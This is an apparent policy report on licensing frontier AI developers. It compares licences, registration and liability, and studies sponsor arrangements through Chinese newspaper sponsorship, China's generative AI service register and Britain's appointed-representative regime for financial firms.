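# Licences, sponsors and accountable supervisors for frontier AI developers

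## What licences, sponsors and regulators each do

Under proposals to license frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable AI systems would need a government's permission to do so, and could lose it. The idea reached a wide public in May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper that sets out one such scheme, lists others who wanted something similar, including Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who would have made licences depend on risk management, pre-release testing and incident reporting. In 2026 it is unclear how far the United States is from such a system. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible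 Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing model releases on unspecified criteria, while Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, pointed out that the president's executive order of June 2026 says it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run it. The company first sets the weights by training a neural network on enormous amounts of text and other data, then adjusts the model's behaviour, often by letting it attempt problems and rewarding success. Before any customer uses the model, staff use it to write software, monitor the company's own computers or help design its successor. The company may then release the model by answering customers'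 requests over the internet while keeping the weights, which lets it change or withdraw the model later, or it may publish the weights and lose that control. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and the number of American firms building them at five to ten, few enough that a regulator could know each one. The dangers that worry people most (help with biological weapons, large cyber attacks, systems that deceive the people running them) would probably appear first at these firms, though Ball and Ramakrishnan stress how much about the size and timing of those dangers remains uncertain.

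### How a licence differs from other controls

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) defines a licence roughly as permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The activity is therefore prohibited until an official approves it. The permission also comes with duties. *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), an essay by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American broadcasting regulator, gives the example of the English Parliament requiring alehouses to hold licences in 1552. A licensed publican could sell ale but was answerable for how the drinkers behaved.

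Disclosure duties are much lighter. The company can carry on its business but must tell the public certain things about it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of existing rules for frontier AI, finds broad agreement that developers should publish a safety plan, often with redactions. Many of these rules also require developers to report incidents, within 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act and by deadlines that depend on severity in California and the European Union.

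Registration means giving information to the government. Like a licence, it can be a condition of starting work. Someone who agrees to act in the United States as the agent of a foreign government, for example, must register within ten days and may not do the work unregistered. A licence differs because an official judges the application and may refuse it, rather than just filing it. American pesticide "registration" requires officials to weigh costs and benefits before approval, so Guha and colleagues treat it as a form of licensing despite its name. They also show that a register achieves little when nobody checks it. In one sample of clinical trials, almost 55 per cent broke the federal reporting rules, and officials were reluctant to impose fines that could have run to thousands of dollars a day.

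Certification is a statement by a competent body that a person, product or process meets a standard. The law determines whether anyone needs the certificate. The Brookings essay gives the example of Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC criteria because it gave off a weak radio signal. Those criteria covered the signal and did not require anyone to judge whether the manufacturer was fit to make toys.

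Unlike all of these, liability applies only after somebody is hurt, when the law makes the responsible party pay. Hylton (2013), writing about defective products, sees an advantage in that: courts respond to real injuries, whereas regulators respond to breaches of their orders, some of which would never have hurt anyone. But a company can pay only what it has. *The Domain of Torts*, an article on the law of accidents, repeats a point from Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman that limits on liability encourage firms to shift risk on to other people. If an accident cost ten times what the company is worth, a lawsuit could recover only a tenth of the loss. This is probably the best reason to make companies get permission in advance.

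Requiring permission in advance has its own drawbacks. According to a Brookings essay, broadcast licences kept competitors out, and the industry gradually eroded the duties of fairness and diversity that were supposed to come with them. The essay also warns that outsiders will operate without a licence. The FCC once shut down a pirate station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and anyone can similarly download a free AI model without permission. This is a serious objection to licensing the use of AI. It has less force against licensing the training of frontier models, which nobody does with equipment at home, but it applies fully once a developer publishes the weights.

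### Licensing the company or approving the product

A company licence permits an organisation to do a kind of work, while a product approval permits the release of one particular product. American law regulates banks and insurers largely through company licences and medicines largely through product approvals. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest this is because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a pill that has left the factory does not normally become more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does later. Some permissions combine elements of both. To sell a vaccine in the United States, a manufacturer must send the regulator its studies, its draft label and information about itself, and the regulator sometimes inspects the plant before deciding. The law calls the resulting permission a licence, though for this report's purposes it is mostly a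 product approval.

Frontier AI looks more like the bank in several respects. For one, it is hard to say in advance which models need approval. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming. An official who examined only finished models would also miss dangers that have nothing to do with any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a thief who steals a valuable training method, an employee who sabotages safety systems, and a company that quietly abolishes the internal body meant to prevent such things.

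Guha and colleagues add two difficulties with approving models one by one. The first is that a general-purpose model has no particular use for a test to imitate, whereas a crash test can imitate the crashes that cars have. The second is that developers update their models often, sometimes to fix faults and sometimes with side effects, so the regulator has to decide which updates need a fresh approval. Requiring one for every update delays repairs, but if no update needs one, the model in use will soon have changed since it was approved.

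Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore choose which companies to regulate by a feature of the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They address whom the rules should cover but not how strict the rules should be, so their argument supports a company licence only for someone who already wants some kind of licence. Their approach also leaves a gap, because a careful company can still produce a dangerous model. Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights, so that seems like a moment when someone ought to examine the model itself.

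*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, partly combines product approval with company licensing. It describes a licence to release a new model widely, which is close to product approval, and suggests that a licence for development may also be necessary because a model could do harm before release. The development licence could require a developer to protect the model against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess risks before each new training run. These requirements apply mostly to the company rather than the model. The paper reserves licensing for the riskiest activities and warns that it could be excessive for the systems of 2023.

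### Five jobs that somebody has to do

Whichever of these a state chooses, it has to find someone for each of five jobs:

- Admitting: deciding who may start, and on what conditions.
- Vouching: standing behind an applicant with one's name, money or position.
- Supervising: watching what the licence holder does afterwards.
- Stopping: ordering the work to cease, or preventing the next step.
- Paying: covering the harm when the other four have failed.

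A regulator is the public authority that admits applicants by granting licences, sets the licence conditions and enforces them. It usually also supervises licence holders and has at least some power to stop them. It can most easily leave vouching and paying to others.

An inspector with a checklist can report that an item is missing, but a supervisor can also demand documents the checklist doesn't mention and decide how to respond. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as the combination of powers to gather information and wide discretion, and warns that supervisors sometimes wield real power with little oversight of their own. The article would allow supervision only where no other form of regulation can do the job, where the aim matters more than the risk of trusting officials with discretion, and where supervision could achieve the aim. It argues that frontier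 AI developers meet this test. The first condition is the hardest to establish because it requires ruling out every alternative, but a field that changes faster than anyone can write rules is at least a plausible candidate.

One body can do all these jobs, or several can divide them. Suppose a company wants to run a cable car up a mountain. In one country, a Mountain Authority does everything: it grants the licence, its engineers vouch for the cable, its inspectors ride the cabins, it can halt the service, and its fund compensates the injured. In a neighbouring country, the transport ministry grants the licence, but only to a company with a certificate from a private engineering firm. A separate inspectorate visits, only a court can halt the service, and an insurer pays for accidents up to 20 million.

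One Friday an inspector in the second country finds a frayed strand, but the court doesn't sit until Monday. If the cable snaps on Saturday and does 50 million of damage, the insurer pays 20 million and the other 30 million falls on the company, or on the victims if the company can't pay. In the first country the inspector can ring a colleague and have the cabins stopped within the hour. But the Authority's own engineers passed that cable in the spring, and the colleague may prefer to wait. Putting the jobs in one body makes it quicker to act but more awkward to admit a mistake. Some of that awkwardness goes away when separate bodies do the jobs, but there are delays and gaps between one body's duty and the next.

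### Three things that go by the name of sponsor

A sponsor is a body other than the regulator that must vouch for a licence holder, or take responsibility for it, before the holder may operate. The word covers three quite different relationships, which people can easily confuse when arguing about sponsors for AI developers.

A patron controls the licence holder. It may own the organisation, appoint its head or have the power to close it, as with the official bodies that must back a Chinese newspaper. If the tourism ministry chose the cable car's manager, it would be a patron. A patron can supervise from the inside and stop things quickly, but it may want obedience or revenue from the licence holder, neither of which keeps the cable car safe.

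One kind of sponsor is a professional who examines the licence holder and stakes their reputation on the result. The private engineering firm does this, as do the accountants, law firms and investment banks that companies hire for large transactions. Such sponsors do not run the business, can usually stop it only by refusing to sign, and are paid by the company they judge.

The third kind is a guarantor, a state or parent firm that accepts legal responsibility for the licence holder, as states do for companies that mine the deep seabed. A guarantor vouches for the licence holder and may also have to pay for damage. It need not know much about cables, but the prospect of paying gives it a reason to learn. The strength of that reason depends on the terms, since a parent firm that promises to cover all damage has far more at stake than one that is liable only for its own carelessness. A guarantor's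 promise is worth very little if it has no money to pay.

### When a gatekeeper can prevent wrongdoing

Legal scholars have studied the paid professional most closely, using the term "gatekeeper". *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) applies the term to private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, and sets four conditions for when the law should make them liable for failing to do so.

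The first is that penalties on the wrongdoer are not enough. If a fine would make the cable car company replace its cable, there is no need to threaten the engineers as well. The second is that private incentives are not enough either because, for example, the engineers' concern for their reputation is too weak to make them refuse a bad cable. Third, the gatekeeper must be able to prevent the wrong whatever the wrongdoer wants. An engineering firm that refuses to sign achieves nothing if the company can operate without a certificate or get one from a more lenient firm. Fourth, the law must be able to make the gatekeeper do its job at reasonable cost. Lecture slides by Boatright (2007) combine the last two conditions, but they can fail separately. For example, the only engineer in the country could block any unsafe cable, but a proper examination might cost more than the cable car earns.

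Liability does not always make gatekeepers behave as intended. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists well-known flaws, including that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor, and that they may work harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. A thick file of signed forms, for example, can protect a gatekeeper in court without making anyone safer. Large transactions also involve several gatekeepers at once. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, finds gaps in American securities law where several firms split the work, and proposes reforms that would compel them to cooperate.

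Kraakman had private parties in mind, so a state acting as guarantor falls outside his definition, but his third and fourth conditions are useful tests for any sponsor. The small number of frontier AI developers makes them easier to supervise, but it also means that a professional body set up to vouch for them would have perhaps five to ten possible American clients, and losing any one of them would hurt it.

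## China requires a sponsor for newspapers but not for AI services

Newspapers and other publications in China each need a sponsoring unit, which founds and manages the publication, a supervising unit, which ranks above the sponsor, and a permit from the state press authority. An American broadcaster needs a licence but not a sponsor. A Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public doesn't need a sponsor either, even though the government is strict about what a chatbot may write. Comparing China's rules for publications and chatbots, which both put words in front of the public, helps to show what a sponsor adds.

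### How a newspaper gets its permit

China's cabinet, the State Council, sets the basic rules in its *Administrative Regulation on Publishing* (2024), the current version, in force since January 2025. The press authority's *Regulations for Administration of Newspaper Publication* (2005) add detailed rules for newspapers, and the *Regulations for Administration of Periodical Publication* do the same for magazines. English translations vary, so the supervising unit is also called the "host unit", the "managing institution" and the "governing authorities".

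Suppose the staff of a provincial museum want to start a weekly newspaper about archaeology. They can't apply on their own. The museum must apply as the sponsoring unit, and it first needs approval from a superior body, such as the province's culture department, which becomes the supervising unit. The newspaper rules require the main sponsor to be subordinate to the supervising unit, and the paper to have its premises in the sponsor's area. This makes it hard to find a more lenient sponsor or supervisor elsewhere in the country.

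The museum then applies to the provincial press authority. It has to name both units, the person who will run the paper, and the source of the money, and the paper must have at least 300,000 yuan of capital. If the province agrees, the application goes to the national press authority, which has 60 days to decide. The national authority also plans the number, types and locations of publishers in China, so it could turn down a good archaeology paper because the plan has no room for it. It would give the museum a reason for refusing. If it approves the application, the culture department signs a registration form, the province issues the permit, and the paper can then apply for an ordinary business licence.

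The authorities can confiscate the copies and equipment of anyone who skips these steps. Once the illegal gains reach 50,000 yuan, they also impose a fine of five to ten times the gains. Some cases go to the criminal courts.

According to China Media Project, which studies Chinese journalism, the supervising unit promises to keep the publication politically in line and to take the blame if things go wrong. Only certain bodies can be supervising units, among them Party and government organs, the trade union federation and the youth league, so no one can launch a private publication. *Administration, Censorship and Control in the Chinese Media* (Scharping, 2007) also reports that the state owned all the media at the time, and that private investors could put money in only as loans.

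Once the paper exists, several bodies have a hand in it:

| Body | What it decides | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher | What goes into each issue | The content, and civil claims, which it pays out of its own assets |
| Sponsoring unit | Whether to apply, and later whether the paper may close or change its head, address or printer | "Direct management responsibility" for the publishing, and civil claims if the paper is only a department of the sponsor |
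| Supervising unit | Whether the sponsor may apply at all | The same management responsibility as the sponsor |
| Provincial press authority | Whether to pass the application on, and whether the paper passes its yearly inspection | Day-to-day oversight in the province |
| National press authority | Whether to approve the paper, how many papers there should be, and whether a paper may change its sponsor | Oversight of publishing nationwide |

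The supervising unit also has to examine issues of the paper after they come out, as do the press authorities, under the 新闻出版总署's *报纸期刊审读暂行办法* (2009), the press authority's rules for reviewing newspapers and magazines. According to CECC's *New Regulations on Newspapers and Magazines Go Into Effect December 1* (2006), an analysis by a United States government commission on China, the press authority can then make the paper print a correction, withdraw an edition or stop publishing. It can also order the two units to "rectify" the paper and leave them to work out how.

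The rules set no clear penalty for a sponsor that fails in its "direct management responsibility". The 2001 version of the State Council's *Regulations on Publication Administration* did not mention sponsors in the corresponding article. The current version does, but its fines and suspensions fall on publishers, printers, importers and distributors, so a sponsor is not fined for managing its newspaper badly. One article provides for dismissing officials of the press authorities or other "relevant authorities" who neglect their supervision with serious results, and that might reach a supervising unit. Otherwise the pressure on a sponsor has to come from inside the Party. According to Scharping, Party committees run the editorial offices and the government bodies above them, and propaganda departments directly appoint the directors and chief editors.

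### The Beijing News gets a new master

The Beijing News started in 2003 with high-level protection. Its supervising unit was the group that publishes Guangming Daily, a national newspaper directly under the Party's Central Committee. Its sponsors were that group and the Nanfang Daily group from Guangdong, a southern province with a tradition of tough reporting.

Patrons like these gave editors room to report on scandals elsewhere. As China Media Project explains, a Chinese newspaper answers to the leaders who control its supervising unit, and those leaders care much more about bad news from their own territory. Newspapers therefore often exposed scandals in other provinces, or at lower levels of government, but not the ones at home. The Party leadership banned this kind of reporting in 2004 after regional officials complained, but it never quite stopped. In 2008, a Shanghai newspaper helped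 to expose the sale of poisoned milk powder, a scandal that first implicated a dairy company and Party officials in Hebei, hundreds of miles away.

The leaders of the city of Beijing could not directly command The Beijing News, a popular, inquisitive newspaper published in their city. On 3 September 2011 the city's official newspaper announced that, with the national press authority's approval, the city had become both supervising unit and sponsor of The Beijing News and of another lively paper, the Beijing Times. According to the notice, the local newspaper market suffered from scattered resources and too many similar products, and the move would give both papers more room to grow.

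China Media Project thought this explanation was nonsense. It preferred the account of a blogger, Bei Feng, who pointed out that the city's propaganda department could now send its bans straight to the newsroom instead of going through the Central Propaganda Department. Some foreign reports blamed official anger over coverage of a fatal train collision in Wenzhou that July. China Media Project doubted this because the collision embarrassed railway officials and leaders in other cities, so Beijing's leaders had little reason to mind the coverage.

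The evidence about motive is circumstantial, and China Media Project's view that the papers would find it harder to report on Beijing was a prediction made in the same month. But the change in the line of command is public record. The authorities moved The Beijing News under someone with more reason to restrain it, without having to show that it had printed anything unlawful or take away its right to publish.

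### Yanhuang Chunqiu loses its editors

For about two decades, the magazine Yanhuang Chunqiu had a friendlier sponsor, an association that liberal-minded retired officials had set up. Du Daozheng, who had once run the press authority, founded the magazine in 1991 to publish frank articles about Chinese history, including the Cultural Revolution and the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. In 2014 the Central Propaganda Department had the Chinese National Academy of Arts, which is affiliated with the Ministry of Culture, take over as sponsor. *Liberal Chinese Journal, Claiming Interference by Overseers, Files Lawsuit* (Zhao, 2016) describes an agreement that the academy would leave staffing and editorial decisions to the magazine.

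The two sides soon fell out. Wu Si, the chief editor, resigned that December. He told Zhao that the academy had tried to keep out articles that strayed from the official version of history, and that some of the clashes had reached the printing factory. In April 2016, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese Court Rejects Lawsuit From Purged Political Magazine* (2016), the state media regulator told the editors that 37 articles published since January broke political guidelines.

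In July 2016 the academy removed Du, who was 93 and in hospital, and gave his job to one of its deputy directors. It demoted the chief editor, put an academy researcher in his place and gave four more of its people senior posts. AP's *Ouster of liberal Chinese magazine publisher marks era's end* (2016) reports that the official reason for Du's removal was a loosely enforced rule against officials serving into old age. The magazine complained that academy staff had moved into the newsroom, where they ate and slept, and that it could no longer post on its website because someone had changed the password.

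Du announced that the magazine would close. He told AP he was afraid that new issues would otherwise go out to its 190,000 subscribers without his approval. The Diplomat's *The Death of a Liberal Chinese Magazine* (2016) reports that his statement disowned anyone who published under the name afterwards. The South China Morning Post's *Liberal magazine folds after purge at the top* (2016) reports that the statement also accused the academy of abandoning the 2014 agreement. Du could stop work, but he could not withdraw the title himself. Under the regulation as it now stands, a publisher that wants to close has to apply through its sponsor, with the supervising unit's consent.

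The former editors also tried to sue the academy. Radio Free Asia reports that an official at the court's filing window told their lawyer, Mo Shaoping, that the court would not take the case. Mo asked for a written refusal, which he needed in order to appeal, but did not get one. A group of intellectuals brought another suit that August, according to Reuters' *China intellectuals sue over magazine, former editor loses appeal* (2016).

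### Who the sponsor answers to

A defender of the Chinese system would say, with some justification, that a sponsor makes somebody answerable. The newspaper rules require every issue to name the sponsoring and supervising units, so readers know whose newspaper it is. A regulator overseeing thousands of publications can call the one body responsible for a paper and expect it to act. When a paper is only a department of a larger organisation, someone it has libelled can sue the sponsor.

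A critic would say that the sponsor mostly gives the authorities control without a public decision. The magazine is the better evidence for this, because the regulator could have acted openly. If the 37 articles contained content that the regulation forbids, the press authority could have suspended the magazine, fined it or withdrawn its permit. In each case a public authority would have been acting against a named publisher for a stated breach, and the editors could have disputed whether the breach was real. Instead the argument was about whether an elderly man should retire. Radio Free Asia also mentions a local enforcement bureau that claimed to have found "illegal publications" in the office, but the change in who ran the magazine came from the sponsor.

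The transfer of The Beijing News is a less clear case because the authorities announced it. But the decisions that would matter to readers came afterwards, when a city official could call the newsroom and ask it to drop a story, and the newspaper would print no notice of the request.

The two claims are compatible. A Chinese sponsor answers for its publication to the Party and the government, but it is responsible for very little to people outside that hierarchy. A newspaper with its own legal status pays civil claims from its own assets, so the sponsor usually doesn't pay them. And because the sponsor's superiors will blame it for trouble, it has a strong incentive to use its control early and quietly. Anyone who proposes a sponsor for AI developers because "someone should be responsible" would have to specify what the sponsor is responsible for and to whom.

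In both stories, patrons also protected publications. The Beijing News could annoy the city government because its patrons outranked it, and Yanhuang Chunqiu published awkward history for two decades under an association of sympathetic veterans. Each lost its protection when someone higher up changed its patron. A change of sponsor needs the same official approval as a new publication, so the state can always choose whether a newspaper's sponsor will protect it or keep it in line. A licensing law that let the government choose AI developers' patrons would give it the same power, even if the first patron was a good one.

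### How an AI service gets on the register

Two friends who can't start an archaeology newspaper can found a company and offer an archaeology chatbot. They would have to follow the Interim Measures on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other material on request), which took effect in August 2023. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must go through a security assessment and an official filing, and this probably applies to a chatbot that anyone can use. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains that providers do this through the local offices of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

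If the friends have built their own model, they next need a national filing for the service. If their chatbot instead sends its questions to a model that another company has already filed, they only need to register with the local authorities.

*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI rules, traces the filing requirement to rules of March 2022 on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which videos or articles a user sees. Companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion had to file them and carry out a security assessment. In January 2023, similar filing duties began to apply to companies that generate synthetic text, voices, images and people.

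In practice, China's filing requirement works much like a licence, as American pesticide "registration" does, because a public service that lacks a required filing risks being taken down. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of the year's legal changes, describes a national campaign in 2025 whose first phase targeted unfiled models. Officials also examined how companies managed their training data, how they kept forbidden content out of answers, and what safeguards they had for medicine, finance and children. How closely filing resembles a licence depends on how readily officials reject applicants, which the published lists don't show because they name only the services that were accepted.

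In this report's terms, the filing is closer to a product approval than a company licence, since it attaches to a service. Its trigger also differs from those in most proposals for frontier developers. A modest chatbot with a large audience is covered because it might sway the public, while a far more powerful model that its developer uses only inside the company would not seem to need a filing. A draft rule that several ministries released for comment in August 2025 would apply earlier, at the research stage. It covers ethics reviews for AI research, with an extra review by outside experts for listed kinds of work, including systems that make decisions with a high degree of autonomy.

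### More than a thousand services and no sponsor

The register grew quickly, from 64 services at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). The total reached 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest count, from the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), is 1,245 services at the end of October 2026, plus 955 applications that run on models already on the register. The register added 133 services and 224 applications in September and October. None of these figures is a count of companies or models, since one company can file several services.

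None of them needed a sponsor. The duties that 解 and colleagues list for recommendation algorithms include the filing, the assessment, a ban on unreasonable price discrimination, a button for turning personal recommendations off and a special mode for children, but no body has to vouch for the company. In July 2026, Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed the filing for the AI model on its Chinese phones, as IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) reports. A foreign company's subsidiary could not have founded a newspaper, because it would have had no eligible sponsor. The person in charge of a newspaper also has to be a Chinese citizen living permanently in China.

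An application that relies on another company's filed model benefits a little from that company's standing, because it goes through an easier procedure than the one the model's owner has already completed. Apple's newer phones in China, for instance, also list the filing numbers of two models from Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. This is a very weak form of vouching, though, because the model's owner can be a private company and the application's provider does not become its subordinate.

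### Who answers once the service is running

Once a service has been filed, the company that provides it is the first to answer for it. Mondaq finds that local penalties have mostly been for failing to control content or failing to file. In June 2025 the regulator's Shanghai office summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with invented characters, because some of the conversations were vulgar. A press official might take a similar complaint to a newspaper's sponsor, but here the regulator dealt directly with the company.

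Large platforms also do some of the policing, which makes them gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense. Shanghai's regulator had 15 of them remove unfiled AI products and tools for copying people's faces and voices without permission. By June 2025, platforms and AI services there had removed or blocked more than 820,000 items and taken down over 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules.

Providers' duties after filing grew in 2025. From September, they have had to label what their systems generate, both visibly and in the file's metadata. That month the national committee for cybersecurity standards also published emergency guidance that sorts incidents into four grades. For incidents at the second-lowest grade or above, such as a large data leak or a serious breach of "core socialist values", a provider should report at once if five incidents occur within 24 hours, more than 10,000 users are affected,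 or the effect might harm society. In October an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that covers both support for the technology and attention to its ethics and risks.

In 2026 the regulator turned to systems that imitate people, with new interim measures on services that interact like a human being and a public consultation on rules for digital humans (黃, *網信辦：就《數字虛擬人信息服務管理辦法》公開徵求意見*). The services that joined the register in September and October 2026 included one human-like service. A new enforcement campaign against misuse of AI applications has been running since April, according to Merits & Tree (2026), a Chinese law firm. The register, the content duties and the campaigns have all expanded, but none of these changes introduced a sponsor requirement.

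AI providers must respect the same "core socialist values" as newspapers, so the lack of a sponsor requirement does not mean that the government cares less about AI. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from an advocacy group for human rights in China, argues that companies increasingly have to build political requirements into their AI systems.

### Why the two systems differ

No official explanation stands out, so this account is partly inference. The best-documented explanation is historical. China Justice Observer's *Engagement by Internet Websites in News Publication* summarises rules of November 2000 that divided news websites into two groups. Sites that belonged to official news organisations could publish news. Other companies' sites could, with approval, republish that news but not gather any. This kept newsgathering within the sponsored press. AI services developed as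 internet services, under the internet regulator, and their rules grew out of those for algorithms. This history shows how newspapers and AI services came to be regulated separately, but not why that continued once chatbots appeared. Chatbots compose new text, so the old distinction between writing news and republishing it does not fit them very well.

Economic growth is another possible reason China doesn't require sponsors for AI services, and there is decent evidence that officials want it. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the capital's more than 200 registered models, about 30 per cent of the national total, as an achievement. The press rules let the state plan the number of publishers, whereas the AI register gained almost 500 services in the first ten months of 2026. Finding a state sponsor for each would slow that growth. Still, wanting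 more AI services is only a plausible motive for not requiring sponsors, and these figures don't show that anyone in government reasoned this way.

Ownership may also help explain the difference. Sponsorship suits the press Scharping describes because the state already owns it, so the museum and its newspaper belong to the same hierarchy. Many Chinese AI services come from companies with private investors, and giving each company a state superior would partly nationalise it. This is an inference from how the press works, and no source on the AI rules confirms it.

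The explanation that matters most for frontier developers, though it has the least direct evidence, is that controlling people gives a government less control over a chatbot than over a magazine. In 2005 a deputy head of the press authority gave its reason for accrediting journalists, which CECC translates as "to control affairs it is necessary to first control people". A new editor can change a magazine's next issue, but nobody reads each of a chatbot's answers before it goes out, and a new chief executive would not alter the model's weights. A government that wants different answers has to control the training data, the filters and the tests. But people still decide whether to train a larger model, whether to use it inside the company and when to release it. A patron would have real power to stop a frontier developer if it could replace those people, for example by announcing, as the arts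 academy did, that somebody had reached retirement age.

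## Financial firms that vouch for other firms

In Britain, a mortgage adviser or insurance seller can work without its own licence if a licensed firm acts as its sponsor and accepts responsibility for it. A customer who gets bad advice can then claim against the licensed firm, whereas the sponsor of a Chinese newspaper usually pays nothing to people the paper has libelled. Companies that sell shares to the public in London or Hong Kong often need a sponsor too, but that sponsor is a paid professional who examines the company and doesn't promise to cover investors' losses.

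### Trading under another firm's authorisation

In Britain, a kitchen fitter who wants to arrange loans for customers normally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. The fitter can avoid applying by becoming the "appointed representative" of an authorised firm, called the principal. According to HM Treasury's *The Appointed Representatives Regime* (2026), a consultation paper on reforming the system, the fitter must have a contract that allows the work, and the principal must accept responsibility for it in writing. The law then treats whatever the fitter does in the agreed business as though the principal had expressly permitted it.

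The principal is therefore a guarantor, but it also does much of a regulator's work. It must check that its representatives are honest and competent, and then supervise them. According to the FCA's *Improving the Appointed Representatives regime through greater use of data* (2023), representatives mostly advise on and arrange financial products, and generally can't manage investments or issue insurance. About 14,000 of them in 2023 were "introducers", who may only refer customers and distribute advertising.

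Parliament created the arrangement in 1986, mainly so that self-employed salespeople could sell an insurer's policies without each needing authorisation. It has since spread to firms with little connection to their principals. Some principals run networks of mortgage brokers, and others, known as "regulatory hosts", lend their authorisation to outside businesses for a fee. In December 2021 about 40,000 representatives worked under 3,600 principals, according to the FCA's *Improving the Appointed Representatives regime* (2021). By February 2026 there were about 34,000 under 2,400, so the average per principal rose from 11 to 14. In 2023 about half of all principals had only one representative, while 4 per cent had more than 50.

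The FCA sees benefits in this. Small firms comply with the rules more cheaply, newcomers can test a service before applying for their own authorisation, and the regulator can reach tens of thousands of businesses by talking to a few thousand.

The guarantee doesn't cover everything, though. If our kitchen fitter, whose contract covers only loans, starts recommending pensions, the principal may not be responsible for the advice. A customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes without a court case, but the ombudsman has to drop the complaint once it is clear that the principal isn't responsible. HM Treasury says such cases are rare and becoming rarer each year, but thinks the result is unfair because customers are very unlikely to expect it. In its *Response to HMT's Call for Evidence on the Appointed Representatives Regime*, the Financial Services Consumer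 Panel adds that some representatives have more than one principal, which makes it harder to work out which one should have been supervising them.

The courts have narrowed this gap. Financial Reporter's *The PII question nobody has answered* (2026), a trade column about professional indemnity insurance, describes a 2024 Court of Appeal decision, KVB Consultants v Jacob Hopkins McKenzie. The court found that a principal could be liable for conduct that its agreement with the representative had expressly prohibited. The rule is tough on principals but sensible if the aim is to make them watch what representatives do as well as what the contract says.

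A principal that is responsible for its representatives also needs to be able to afford claims against them. The FCA found that most principals held adequate insurance for their representatives, but a minority had only partial cover or relied on policies that the representatives had bought. It also found that some policies excluded so much that they were of little use. When a firm can't pay, a compensation scheme pays eligible customers up to certain limits. Other financial firms fund that scheme through a levy, so careful firms help cover claims against careless principals that have run out of money.

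### Complaints and supervisory cases

The FCA reported in its 2021 paper that principals generate on average 50 to 400 per cent more complaints and supervisory cases than other authorised firms. Supervisory cases were higher for principals in all five sectors it examined. Thomas (2021), in *ARs trigger three times more insurance complaints than DA firms*, read the FCA's chart as showing about three cases per principal in general insurance and protection, against one per ordinary firm. Principals and their representatives also accounted for 61 per cent of the £1.1 billion in claims on the compensation scheme from 2018 to the middle of 2019.

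Counting cases per firm is a crude comparison, because a principal with 300 representatives deals with far more customers than a firm with none and would get more complaints even if everyone behaved equally well. The FCA therefore also compared complaints with revenue, and principals still did worse, especially small ones. Its later policy statement, FCA (2022), reports the same pattern for supervisory cases.

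That mostly accounts for differences in size, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining difference is due to the arrangement itself. Representatives may sell the sorts of product that go wrong more often, whoever sells them. Claims on the compensation scheme can also arrive years after the sale, so the 61 per cent partly reflects older conduct. It seems fair to conclude that principals as a group carry more risk, but the 400 per cent figure doesn't measure the effect of having a representative.

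In one FCA case, a principal had taken on an introducer shortly after a court sent one of the introducer's directors to prison for fraud. The FCA found that the principal had too few staff to oversee its many introducers and didn't understand the risks of its own business. The principal agreed to stop recruiting, reviewed its existing introducers, dropped most of them and then ceased trading. Another principal had added introducers so quickly that it lacked the staff to take them on properly. In a 2021 survey, most principals did regular checks, but 38 per cent looked for criminal records only when they first appointed someone.

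From December 2022 the FCA tightened its rules on oversight and made principals report more about their representatives. It had already begun charging principals £250 a year for each full representative and £75 for each introducer, to pay for closer supervision. Between July 2022 and August 2023 its new department's work led principals to end their relationships with more than 1,300 representatives they had vouched for, nearly 4 per cent of all representatives.

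### A licence to be a principal

Under the law as it stood in 2025, any authorised firm could become a principal without asking the FCA for further permission. Nobody had to check whether a firm that the FCA had approved to run its own business could also oversee someone else's. After the finance company Greensill Capital collapsed, Parliament's Treasury Committee found that firms might be using the system for purposes well beyond the original one.

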